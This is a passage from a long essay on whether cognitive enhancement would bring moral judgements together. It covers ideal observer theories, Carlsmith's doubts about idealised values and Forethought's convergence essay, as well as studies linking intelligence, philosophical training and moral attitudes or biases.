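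Cognitive enhancement matters on all these theories because it would move people towards the ideal. Better memory would bring them closer to Firth's observer, a more vivid imagination to Lewis's conditions, and better reasoning to Smith's. Changes to cognitive architecture are harder to assess. Lewis says his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if we had been differently disposed. An enhancement that helped people imagine a thing more fully would help them find out whether they were disposed to value it, but one that gave them a new disposition might make them value it without showing that it had been valuable all along.

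On Firth's definition, "B is worse than A" means that every ideal observer would prefer A to B. So if one ideal observer would prefer A and another would prefer B, B is neither worse nor better than A. Ben-Moshe cites Thomas Carson's view that ideal observers might agree about only some moral issues, which would place ethics somewhere between full objectivity and full relativism. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls non-convergence a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's.

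### Can one mind compare every life?

In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a different doubt, about whether even one ideal judge is possible. They were discussing the idea that the best life for you is the one you would choose if you knew what every possible life would be like. A description of a life can leave out how it feels to live it, so the judge seems to need to experience each one.

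The judge could live the lives one after another, but memories of the earlier lives would change how it experienced the later ones. Someone who remembers twenty years as a concert pianist can't find out what it is like to be a farmer who has never imagined living any other way. The judge could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. It would then have thousands of memories formed from incompatible points of view. It is unclear how it should weigh them, or whether the shock of recovering them would leave it fit to judge.

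Part of the difficulty is that the judge's character will influence how it ranks the lives. A contented recluse and a restless adventurer experience a quiet evening very differently, and nobody can be both at once. A judge with no particular character may have no basis for ranking the lives. If the judge's character is very different from yours, it is also unclear why its choice should settle what is good for you.

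Enhancement could give a judge enough memory to store all the lives, but more memory would not make their points of view compatible. This incompatibility also matters for the mere addition paradox, even though a judge can picture twenty people without living many lives. Parfit stipulates that some people have a welfare level of 80 and others 100. In a real population, a judge would have to compare how well a recluse and an adventurer were doing before adding up their welfare.

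### Many ways to idealise

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used to favour the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he asks which idealised version this is, since you could be idealised in many ways and the resulting versions may value different things.

The view works well for simple factual mistakes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot with no feelings. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness. Giovanni has a harder problem. He believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would give up the third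 belief, whereas Peter Singer, who made this kind of example famous, gave up the second.

Learning more about children and suits won't settle which belief Giovanni should drop. Carlsmith points out that followers of Hume should expect this. If people can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts they know now, they won't be able to work it out from all the facts either.

The order in which people learn things may also affect the values they end up with. A person who reads the Stoics before falling in love may develop different values from someone who falls in love first. Some experiences may change a person's values so much that it is hard to say whether they count as learning. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist discovers that it would make her an egoist too. She now thinks of the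 book as brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had enlightened her. Whether her idealised self is an egoist depends on whether idealising her includes reading the book.

Carlsmith's most extreme example is "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons it can't explain to a human. Carlsmith would be inclined to create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith has no list of values written down in his brain that he could use to check whether galaxy Joe still shares them. Human values are a jumble, and on this theory the idealised self's attitudes are what make something valuable for him.

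Reflective equilibrium is an obvious candidate for the one correct method of idealising, but it leaves people to decide how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. In science, they can choose whichever balance leads to accurate predictions. But someone who thinks that idealisation creates moral truth has no independent answer to test the methods against.

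People could instead choose the method they now prefer. But they may be torn between methods, or may prefer a bad one, such as a process that locks in their current beliefs before they have learned much. They could also ask which method their idealised selves would choose, but this is circular, because different idealised selves may each approve of the process that produced them. Carlsmith argues that this kind of self-approval is too easy to come by. Even someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might describe the change as seeing the light.

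He also finds it hard to say where idealisation should stop. If ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years would be good judges of what he should value, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years might catch some of their mistakes. This is a problem for a theory that needs a particular stopping point to define what is valuable, though it is not an objection to thinking for longer in practice.

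Carlsmith allows that different methods might eventually converge, and that they could overlap a lot even without full convergence. None of his plausible idealised selves would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be fairly sure these would be mistakes for him. He concludes that idealised selves can be useful advisers but none has final authority. People have to decide which of them to listen to, and this decision partly creates their values.

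Other philosophers give reasons to expect partial agreement. Davidson argued that the values of enlightened people who fully understood one another would converge, but Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, argues that this follows only for a limited range of fairly basic values. Ben-Moshe defends a less godlike observer based on Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined bystander who is well informed and has no stake in the matter. Smith observed that spending habits that would seem too frugal in a Polish nobleman would seem extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam. On Ben-Moshe's reading, each society's impartial spectator may endorse such local differences but may also share that society's biases. A universal impartial spectator, who takes everyone affected into account, limits what any society's standards can permit and rules out slavery and genocide.

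This kind of agreement would still be valuable, especially where people have not reached it. But it probably wouldn't settle whether A is better than B. The judges might all agree that both are better than twenty people in agony and still disagree about which of the two is better.

### Two ways out of the same paradox

The mere addition paradox has the same structure as Giovanni's problem, since its three judgements cannot all be true if "better than" is transitive.

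Suppose two people, Maya and Tom, begin with the same high confidence in each of the three judgements. Since at most two of the judgements can be true, a consistent person's probabilities for them can't add up to more than 200%. Maya's add up to 255%, and so do Tom's, so each person has to remove at least 55 percentage points in total.

| Judgement | Both at first | Maya afterwards | Tom afterwards |
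|---|---|---|---|
| A+ is no worse than A | 90% | 90% | 35% |
| B is better than A+ | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| B is worse than A | 80% | 25% | 80% |
| Total | 255% | 200% | 200% |

Maya gives a lot of weight to simple principles and distrusts her reactions to whole populations, so she decides that B is probably better than A. Tom trusts those reactions more, so he concludes that adding people at 40 probably makes the world worse, as a critical-level view with a high enough threshold implies. Neither has contradicted themselves or got a fact wrong. More working memory would help each of them see the consequences of their own choice, but it wouldn't make Maya's choice more logical than Tom's.

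If Maya and Tom had agreed beforehand about how likely every combination of the three judgements was, logic and probability theory would require them to respond in the same way to learning that one combination was impossible. But people don't usually start with the same opinions about every combination, even when they are equally confident in each judgement on its own. Maya and Tom's later disagreement comes from a difference in their starting opinions that their first answers didn't show.

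A realist can reply that Maya and Tom have stopped reasoning too early. Huemer argues that biases explain much of people's dislike of huge populations. If Tom came to think a similar bias explained his preference for A, he would have a reason to trust that preference less. Maya might find that she accepted the first judgement only because she was considering whether the extra people would be glad to exist, not whether the world was better. An enhanced mind could discover many more arguments like these, and some might be strong enough to move everyone toward the same view.

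The realist can also question whether Maya and Tom are both faultless. They may both be faultless if reasoners can make mistakes only about logic and non-moral facts. But if some moral considerations really are weightier than others, one of them may have given a consideration the wrong weight. Realism can be true even if further argument would never produce agreement, since a fact can exist that nobody ever discovers. But if idealised judgement is what makes moral claims true, a permanent disagreement between ideal versions of Maya and Tom would mean that the question has no single answer.

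The realist's reply shows that disagreement could be resolved even if logic alone can't resolve it, but it gives little reason to expect a decisive argument. People have been looking for one for decades, and arguments about the paradox usually rely on another judgement that one side can reject. Enhanced agents might do better, but that depends partly on whether anything besides logic leads different people towards the same answer.

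### Forethought's doubts about convergence

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, discusses whether most people would come to accept the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. It is about a future in which people have superintelligent AI advisers, but many of its arguments apply to any large increase in people's ability to reflect.

Forethought accepts that people already agree about a lot, and that many of their moral disputes are really about facts. But some of this agreement may be temporary. People who think only pleasure matters and people who think only satisfied preferences matter both want everyone to be healthy, because health helps with both. With enough technology, the first group might aim for a state of uninterrupted bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, and the second might think this was a terrible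 waste.

The essay compares reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same place and each walk ten metres will still be near each other, but if they walk a hundred miles in slightly different directions, they will end up far apart. If moral reflection is partly random, more of it may increase disagreement. In a completely random walk, the typical distance between two walkers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so taking a hundred times as many steps would leave them about ten times as far apart. Enhancement could increase disagreement further if people changed themselves in different ways, but it would reduce disagreement if good arguments regularly led them towards the same views.

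Forethought argues that convergence is less likely if there are no moral truths independent of people's attitudes. Ethics then has many "free parameters", choices that logic and the facts leave open, and people with different starting intuitions have little reason to make them all in the same way. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best or what counts as pleasure. Methods of idealisation add further choices, such as how much to value consistency and how far to let reflection take you from your original views.

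This argument is strongest against the hope that people will agree about everything. Forethought asks whether humanity will achieve most of the value it could, and assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve that much. Many moral questions can be settled with much less agreement. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is most pleasurable can still agree that B is better than A, once they accept the welfare levels in the example. Reflection might therefore settle many particular questions even if people still disagree greatly about what an ideal world would be like.

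Motivation is another obstacle. Forethought distinguishes wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, from wanting a particular thing that you happen to think is best. Someone who wants to help the poor may have no interest in discovering that another cause is better. People might also reject the advice of their more reflective selves. Even if you suspected that after countless years of moral reflection you would no longer think your partner's interests deserved special weight, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

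According to Forethought, moral realism would make shared beliefs more likely, but it might also make the truth less appealing, because morality could require something very different from what people already want. If moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests; if not, they may learn the truth and ignore it. Only avoiding the truth directly threatens moral knowledge, because people can know a moral truth without caring about it, as an indifferent Caligula might.

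Forethought concludes that widespread agreement on the correct view, together with the motivation to act on it, is unlikely but not impossible. It especially doubts the common idea that humans would agree with each other after reflection while aliens and AI systems would not. Shared human preferences seem too vague to lead everyone to the same precise answers. If humans agreed for another reason, such as much stronger arguments for the truth, or something in good experiences that inclines anyone who has them to believe they are good, the same reason might also lead minds quite unlike ours to agree. Such experiences could help show that pleasure is good, but would help less in showing whether ten new people's happiness makes up for losses to ten others.

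### What agreement would prove

Even if enhanced people did agree, they might be wrong. Forethought warns that people easily mistake convergence for progress, because they judge the past by the values they ended up with. Modern values may have spread because they suited industrial economies or powerful countries promoted them. The leaders of the Mormon Church, for instance, gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The pressure explains how this agreement began, but it doesn't show that polygamy is wrong.

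Agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently. Suppose three judges face a question with two possible answers, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If all three always make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

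The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the judges give one shared answer to half of the questions and judge the other half independently.

| Judges' errors | Majority is right | All three agree | They are right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78.4% | 37.0% | 92.7% |
| Shared on half the questions | 74.2% | 68.5% | 76.1% |
| Always shared | 70.0% | 100.0% | 70.0% |

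Judges who share errors agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence. An enhancement could have this effect if everyone used the same one. Suppose three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, which makes their majority verdict right 78.4% of the time. If a drug made each judge right 75% of the time but caused them all to make the same errors, each judge would improve, but their majority verdict would be right only 75% of the time.

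A common method could produce agreement without improving anyone. If an implant made people insensitive to losses suffered by those who are already well off, Maya and Tom might both end up preferring B. The implant would have caused their agreement, and a different implant might have made them both prefer A. Carlsmith discusses a related test for persuasion. If a speaker could have convinced you of anything, that counts against trusting the change in your views. He points out that the test is incomplete, since some ideas might take hold because of their content and still be a kind of brainwashing.

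Independence is useful only if the judges are right more than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of three independent judges is right only 35.2% of the time. Street's argument about evolution therefore raises a problem even for people who have never taken the same drug. They may have inherited similar distortions, so their errors may not be independent, and if moral realism is true, they may have little reason to think they do better than chance.

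Agreement would be better evidence if it came from people who started with opposing views and used different kinds of enhancement. If they all came to rank A and B the same way, neither their original opinions nor a shared method could easily explain it. Realists could then treat the agreement as some evidence that the enhanced people had found the truth, though a bias common to all humans might also explain it.

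Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea so powerful that every version of him would adopt it on the way to full information, even though it is still in some sense wrong. A realist can say that the idea is wrong because it conflicts with the moral facts. Someone who thinks that fully informed selves determine what is valuable would find it much harder to say what mistake they had all made.

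## Do more intelligent people judge better or agree more?

People already differ in intelligence, so psychologists can look for hints of what enhancement might do without enhancing anyone. In *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, Deary, Batty and Gale (2008) compared the intelligence of 7,070 people at age ten with their social attitudes at thirty. The sample was representative of people born in Britain in 1970. Children with higher general intelligence, the common factor behind performance on different mental tests, tended to grow up more opposed to racism, more supportive of working women, more socially liberal and more trusting of the democratic system. The association was strong, and similar for men and women.

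### The missing answer key

The title of the study calls these attitudes enlightened. Most readers will agree about racism, but the data can't show that they are right. Someone who thinks social liberalism has been bad for families could read the same results as evidence that clever children grow up to hold mistaken views. Without an agreed standard for which attitudes are correct, the study can show how intelligence correlates with certain opinions, but not with moral reliability.

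Suppose a researcher marks people's answers to yes-or-no moral questions with a key that is right on a fraction *k* of the questions, and the key's mistakes are independent of the participants' mistakes. The difference between two groups' scores then equals the real difference in their accuracy multiplied by 2*k* − 1. If *k* is 0.8, a group that is 10 percentage points more accurate scores only 6 points higher. If *k* is 0.5, the groups score the same, and if *k* is 0.4, the more accurate group scores 2 points lower.

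In practice the mistakes are probably related. Most researchers have done well on tests and spent years at universities. If they share some moral errors with other people of that background, those people will match the key more often without judging any better.

Tests of moral reasoning have the same problem. The Defining Issues Test asks people which considerations matter most in a dilemma, and gives higher scores to people who choose the ones that Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development places at its later stages. According to the review *Intelligence and Moral Development*, students of high academic ability tend to score higher than others, though ability does not predict scores consistently. Even a perfect correlation would show only that able students reason in the way Kohlberg thought most mature.

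We can treat the opinions of intelligent people as probably correct, much as Rawls relied on his competent judges, only if we have a separate reason to think that intelligence makes people more reliable moral judges.

### Prejudice against whom?

Racial prejudice seems to be the easiest case in which to tell whether more intelligent people judge better. In *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, Hodson and Busseri (2012) analysed two British data sets totalling 15,874 people and found that lower intelligence in childhood predicted more racism in adulthood, largely because it also predicted conservative ideology. Across similar studies, the correlation between cognitive ability and prejudice has averaged about −0.19, so differences in ability account for less than 4% of the variation in prejudice.

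These studies mostly covered disadvantaged groups. *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice* (Brandt and Crawford, 2016) covered a wider range, using a representative sample of 5,914 Americans. It measured ability with a ten-item vocabulary test and prejudice with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a group. People with lower scores were colder towards groups that Americans see as liberal or unconventional, and towards groups that people do not choose to join, such as ethnic minorities. People with higher scores were colder towards groups seen as conservative, conventional and freely chosen. Overall, both sets of people were about equally biased. Brandt told Medical Xpress (2016) that vocabulary correlates well with other measures of ability but is an incomplete measure of it.

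Brandt and Crawford's later review, *Studying a heterogeneous array of target groups can help us understand prejudice* (2019), describes the earlier findings as incomplete rather than incorrect. In their research, the best predictors of prejudice, such as the belief that a group's values conflict with one's own, apply to groups of every kind. Intelligence predicts less prejudice towards some groups and more towards others, which suggests that it has more to do with whom people dislike than with how prejudiced they are overall.

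This doesn't settle whether more intelligent people are morally better, worse or the same. Brandt and Crawford define prejudice as a negative evaluation of a group, or of a person because of their group, so coldness towards rich people counts in the same way as coldness towards an ethnic minority. But someone could reasonably think it much worse to dislike people for their ancestry than for an organisation they chose to join, and conclude that the high scorers' dislikes were less objectionable. Brandt and Crawford themselves say that prejudice towards vulnerable groups may be the vilest kind.

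### Weaker moral convictions

Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates asked British adults how much they cared about six "moral foundations", concerns that some psychologists think lie behind most moral intuitions. Care and equality protect individuals, while proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity hold groups together. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 802 people filled in the moral questionnaire in the first study, and 463 of them later took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. Another 857 people did both in the second study, for which the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

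In both studies, people who did better on the tests gave less weight to all six foundations, including care, though the associations were modest. This result does not fit the expectation that intelligence makes people more compassionate, but it is hardly evidence that intelligence makes them judge worse. A thoughtful person may avoid the top of a rating scale because they can think of exceptions. Both studies also relied on self-reports, so people who scored higher on the tests may care just as much about others in practice.

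Another questionnaire study, of general values, partly conflicts with this finding. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that more intelligent people value benevolence more, though the association was weak and came entirely from crystallised intelligence, which reflects what people have learned. Both findings could be true if more intelligent people rate everything a little lower but rank benevolence higher relative to other values.

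### Trolleys and reflection

Research on sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by killing one, might seem to link good thinking with consequentialism. Joshua Greene's dual-process model holds that quick, automatic reactions usually favour rights and duties, while slower deliberation usually favours the consequentialist option of saving more people.

Many researchers have tested this with the cognitive reflection test, a set of arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. *Bright mind, moral mind?*, by Bostyn, De keersmaecker and colleagues, reports four correlations between scores on this test and consequentialist answers to moral questions. The smallest study, with 41 people, found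 a correlation of 0.39. The other three, with 246 to 316 people each, found 0.15, 0.08 and zero. Weighted by sample size, the four average about 0.09.

The reflection test measures both the ability and the willingness to think hard. Bostyn and colleagues therefore measured ability separately, giving 421 Belgian students a timed set of logic problems and 254 North Americans a vocabulary test. Intelligence had essentially no correlation with consequentialist judgement (−0.02). The data supported the absence of a correlation about seven times as strongly as the positive correlation the researchers had expected. They warn that real decisions may demand more thought than made-up cases with known outcomes.

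Experimenters have also tried to change how much people think, for example by hurrying them, giving them a pattern to memorise or telling them to reflect. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 such studies with 14,003 participants. More deliberation raised consequentialist judgement by 0.06 standard deviations, a tiny effect that was not quite statistically significant. Studies that contradict the model seem to be less likely to be published, and one correction for this moved the estimate to −0.02. Simpson, however, says in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas* that there is considerable evidence for a link between reflection and consequentialist judgement.

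A reliable link would still be hard to interpret. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that people with strong psychopathic traits also tend to choose killing one person to save five. They probably mind killing the one less than others do, rather than caring more about the five. Researchers can't separate these motives using a standard trolley case, nor can they distinguish people who respect a rule against killing from people who prefer to do nothing whatever the situation. Studies that separate these factors can produce different results. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports the effect stated in its title, which we wouldn't expect if deliberation simply made people consequentialists.

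### What schooling and class contribute

Intelligent children tend to stay in education longer, and universities pass on opinions as well as skills. A researcher who ignores education may therefore mistake an effect of university for an effect of intelligence. But comparing only people with equal schooling may hide a real effect of intelligence, if being intelligent changed people's attitudes by getting them into university. In Deary and colleagues' study, educational qualifications explained part of the link between childhood intelligence and adult attitudes, while the social class of people's jobs explained none of it.

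*Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of 2,769 young people from Minnesota families, *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?* (Isen, Ludeke and colleagues, 2024). At 17, intelligence was not associated with traditional attitudes such as respect for authority and strict moral standards. Over the next twelve years, people who went to college became less traditional, and the most intelligent changed the most. Among those who didn't go, intelligence made no measurable difference to how attitudes changed over the same period.

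This has at least two possible explanations. Intelligent students may be better at understanding good arguments, in which case college may have improved their moral judgement. Or they may be quicker to notice which opinions carry prestige and adopt them. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, or even whether college caused the change, since people who skip college often marry and have children earlier. The participants were also mostly white people from one region of the United States.

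Some historical evidence fits the second explanation. According to The Journalist's Resource, Wodtke found that white Americans with high verbal scores generally reject anti-black prejudice today, but that high scorers born earlier in the twentieth century expressed attitudes close to old-fashioned racism. If intelligence by itself led people to the truth about race, it should have helped the earlier generation more. Today's high scorers also don't necessarily support policies to reduce racial inequality, though we have no independent way to check whether they should.

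Childhood poverty can affect both ability and attitudes, and so create a correlation between them even if neither affects the other. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* found that, in a British sample of 24,140 people, those who grew up disadvantaged did worse on cognitive tests and were less trusting. PsyPost reports that the link between ability and trust was about half as strong among disadvantaged people as among those from better-off families. Low trust may not be a mistake, either, since people whose neighbours often cheated them have some reason to be wary.

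### Measures that need no moral answer key

Researchers can partly avoid the scoring problem by looking for mistakes that everyone would recognise as mistakes. They can show that a person's judgements contradict each other without knowing which one is false, as with Parfit's three judgements about A, A+ and B. They can also test whether a person's answer changes when the same choice is worded differently. For example, someone might accept a treatment when told that it will certainly save 200 of 600 people, but reject it for a gamble when told that 400 will certainly die. The factual beliefs that support a moral view are even easier to check.

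None of these measures comes close to measuring moral reliability. Gibbard's coherent Caligula would pass all of them. Using them also requires some agreement about what is irrelevant. Psychologists call it "omission bias" when people judge harm caused by acting to be worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing, but many moral philosophers think there is a real difference between killing someone and letting them die.

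Intelligence helps less on these measures than one might expect. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability, including framing effects, omission bias and myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports one's own side. In a further experiment, more able people were better at avoiding certain other errors, such as accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. So someone with more cognitive ability might contradict themselves less and still be swayed by how a question is worded.

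*Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) examines whether intelligent people recognize their own biases. Most people have a "bias blind spot": they think others are more prone to biases than they are. In the paper's two studies, people with higher cognitive ability did not have a smaller blind spot for any of the classic biases, and if anything had a slightly larger one. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. Schaefer and Savulescu hope to help people avoid bias, and these results suggest that making people cleverer would not be enough.

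### Using numbers to defend a side

Intelligence might even make some errors worse by giving people better tools for defending what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* by giving 1,111 Americans a small table of results to interpret. In one version, the table was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
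|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The data suggest that the cream did harm, since about 75% of those who used it improved, compared with about 84% of those who did not. The largest number makes the cream look effective, but people who were good with numbers were more likely to see that it did harm. Other participants saw the same figures presented as data on whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns.

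In the handgun version, people were more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, by 25 percentage points for the less numerate and 45 for the highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues argue that the highly numerate did the extra arithmetic and found the mistake when the tempting first impression was unwelcome, but didn't bother when it was welcome.

This experiment avoids the scoring problem because arithmetic determines the correct reading of the table. It is reasonable to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one, so some of the difference may come from people's earlier beliefs about gun laws rather than party loyalty. That would make the behaviour less alarming, though it would not excuse misreading the table.

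Attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. Kahan and Peters defended it against one reported failure in *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2017). Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand later failed to replicate it in *No Association between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* (2023). It now seems unsafe to say that being good with numbers makes people more partisan. But the failed replication does not show that numeracy protects people from partisanship, which is what an optimist about enhancement would want.

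### Do abler people agree more?

Chalmers observed that the most able philosophers disagree about as much as other philosophers do, but American survey data show some sign that more intelligent people in general agree more. *Education, Intelligence, and Attitude Extremity* measured how far people's answers about economic, social and environmental policy were from neutral, and found that more intelligent people tended to hold more moderate views.

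People who answer near the middle of a scale are bound to be closer to each other than people at opposite ends. But two people can both tick the middle box because they are unsure or see strong arguments on each side, which is different from having discovered the same answer. The middle also depends on which options the survey's designers wrote down.

*Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* offers a reason why cognitive ability might shift everyone's opinions the same way and still increase disagreement. In its model, the better arguments about harm and fairness favour some policies over their alternatives. More able people are better at recognising such arguments, and liberals rely on them more exclusively than conservatives do. Ability should therefore increase support for these policies, especially among liberals. Suppose 60% of less able liberals and 50% of less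 able conservatives support one of these policies, compared with 85% of more able liberals and 60% of more able conservatives. Support is higher among the more able in both camps, but the gap between the camps is 25 points instead of 10.

This resembles what happened to Maya and Tom, who reasoned equally well from different starting weights. It also shows why a correlation between intelligence and an opinion is poor evidence of convergence, since the average opinion can move a long way while people who began on different sides move further apart.

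### Beyond the human range

Most of these studies compare people whose abilities differ by a few standard deviations at most, and nobody has data anywhere near a mind 20 standard deviations above the human average. Extending the average correlation of −0.19 to such a mind would put its prejudice 3.8 standard deviations below average, but the trend may not continue that far. Water, for example, changes very little between 20 and 60 degrees but boils at 100. The tests are also limited, since a ten-word vocabulary test cannot distinguish between two people who both know all ten words.

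The studies of natural ability also compare different people, with different upbringings and schooling, whereas an enhancement would change someone who already had experiences and opinions. And every participant chose from answers that ordinary people had written, so someone much more intelligent who thought population ethics needed a new concept could not have given that answer.

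## What ethical training and altered brain chemistry do to moral judgement

Training and drugs come closer to enhancement than natural differences in intelligence do. Philosophy departments spend years teaching people to reason about morality, and experimenters can alter a volunteer's brain chemistry within hours. Both fall far short of what Walker hopes for, but they offer hints about whether practice removes moral errors and how easily moral judgement changes without any argument.

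### Which case comes first

Most people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, but wrong to push a man in front of it to save the five. Philosophers often defend this difference with the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. But people's answers also depend on which case they see first. They tend to condemn the push in either order, but they are less likely to approve of diverting the boxcar if they see the push first.

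Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of cases influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced other people. To see whether reflection would reduce this effect, they then tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects for *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This half took about twice as long as the rest.

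None of this reduced the effect of order. Among everyone who judged the push and the switch, 24% rated them as equally good or bad when the switch came first, and 45% when the push came first. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said their opinions were already stable, were no less affected by order. When a version in which a trapdoor replaces the push is also counted, the figure rose from 26% to 56% for professors specialising in ethics and from 42% to 52% for other philosophers, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. People who had to reflect were less likely to rate the two acts as equal, but their answers depended just as much on order.

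As long as the question has a correct answer, the order of the cases caused errors, whether or not the two acts are equivalent. People were randomly assigned which case to see first, so the two groups should have been equally good judges. If the acts are equivalent, 24% of one group and 45% of the other were right; if they aren't, 76% and 55% were. Either way, one order made people 21 percentage points less accurate.

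Carlsmith worried that the order in which people learn things might determine the values they end up with. Here, a difference of a minute or so changed some people's verdicts. It may also affect their principles, which would be worrying because philosophers use principles to check their reactions to cases. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw the switch first endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, compared with 46% of those who saw the push first. But the later study found no such effect, and the corresponding figures were 59% and 62%.

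### Lives saved and lives lost

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about disasters such as a disease that will kill 800 people if nobody acts. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one in four chance of saving them all. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the question described how many people would die, and 32% chose it when the question described how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. Of the philosophers, 62% said they already knew about such framing effects.

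Averaged over the two wordings, philosophers chose the gamble 55.5% of the time. So if one programme is better, they chose it at most 55.5% of the time, barely better than chance. However, both programmes save 200 people on average, so a philosopher could think them equally good and choose arbitrarily. Letting the wording decide would then be a less serious mistake.

The psychologist David Mandel has a more generous explanation. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the safe programme look better in that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected people's second answers as much as their first, but it had less effect once they had seen a similar problem framed the other way.

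Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found one possible benefit of training. They tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man on a pier can save five swimmers by making a noise that attracts a shark, which will kill a fisherman on its way to the pier. Laypeople were more likely to say he should make the noise when the statement mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. Philosophers showed no significant effect. But this difference may not hold after correcting for the number of effects tested, and the wording of a problem like the one about the disease still swayed the philosophers.

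These results are evidence against the idea that practice at moral reasoning protects people from well-known biases. They also suggest that more memory wouldn't help much, since comparing two short scenarios takes little memory. It is less clear how far the results apply to philosophers' considered work. Someone writing a paper on trolley problems may go back and forth between the cases for months. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the most famous papers on the subject, would change her mind about the cases if she saw them in reverse order.

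### How far philosophers agree

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report on a larger follow-up to the 2009 survey that Chalmers used as evidence of philosophy's slow progress. In 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world to take it, and 1,785 completed it. Respondents could endorse several theories at once more easily than in 2009.

| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
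|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37% | 25% |
| Deontology | 32% | 20% |
| Consequentialism | 31% | 21% |

No theory has majority support in these figures. They don't show a trend since 2009, because the group of philosophers and the answer options both changed. Philosophers agreed more about specific cases. 63% said that one ought to turn the trolley, and 13% said that one ought not to. 56% were against pushing the man off the bridge, and 22% were in favour.

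If studying ethics led people to the right answers, we might expect specialists to agree more than other philosophers do. Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether it is permissible to eat animals. Among all respondents, 45% accepted or leaned towards vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 49% of specialists in normative ethics, the study of which acts are right. The specialists' answers were close to those of the whole group, and they were still roughly evenly divided. This is only one question, and people who already care about animals may be more likely to specialise in ethics.

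### How ethicists behave

Specialists might have learned something about morality that shows in their conduct instead. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. The detailed results are in a draft of the paper, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011). Among the ethicists, 60% said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other fields. (The gap between the two groups of philosophers is wider than in Bourget and Chalmers's survey, but people can think something bad and still permissible.) Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other fields.

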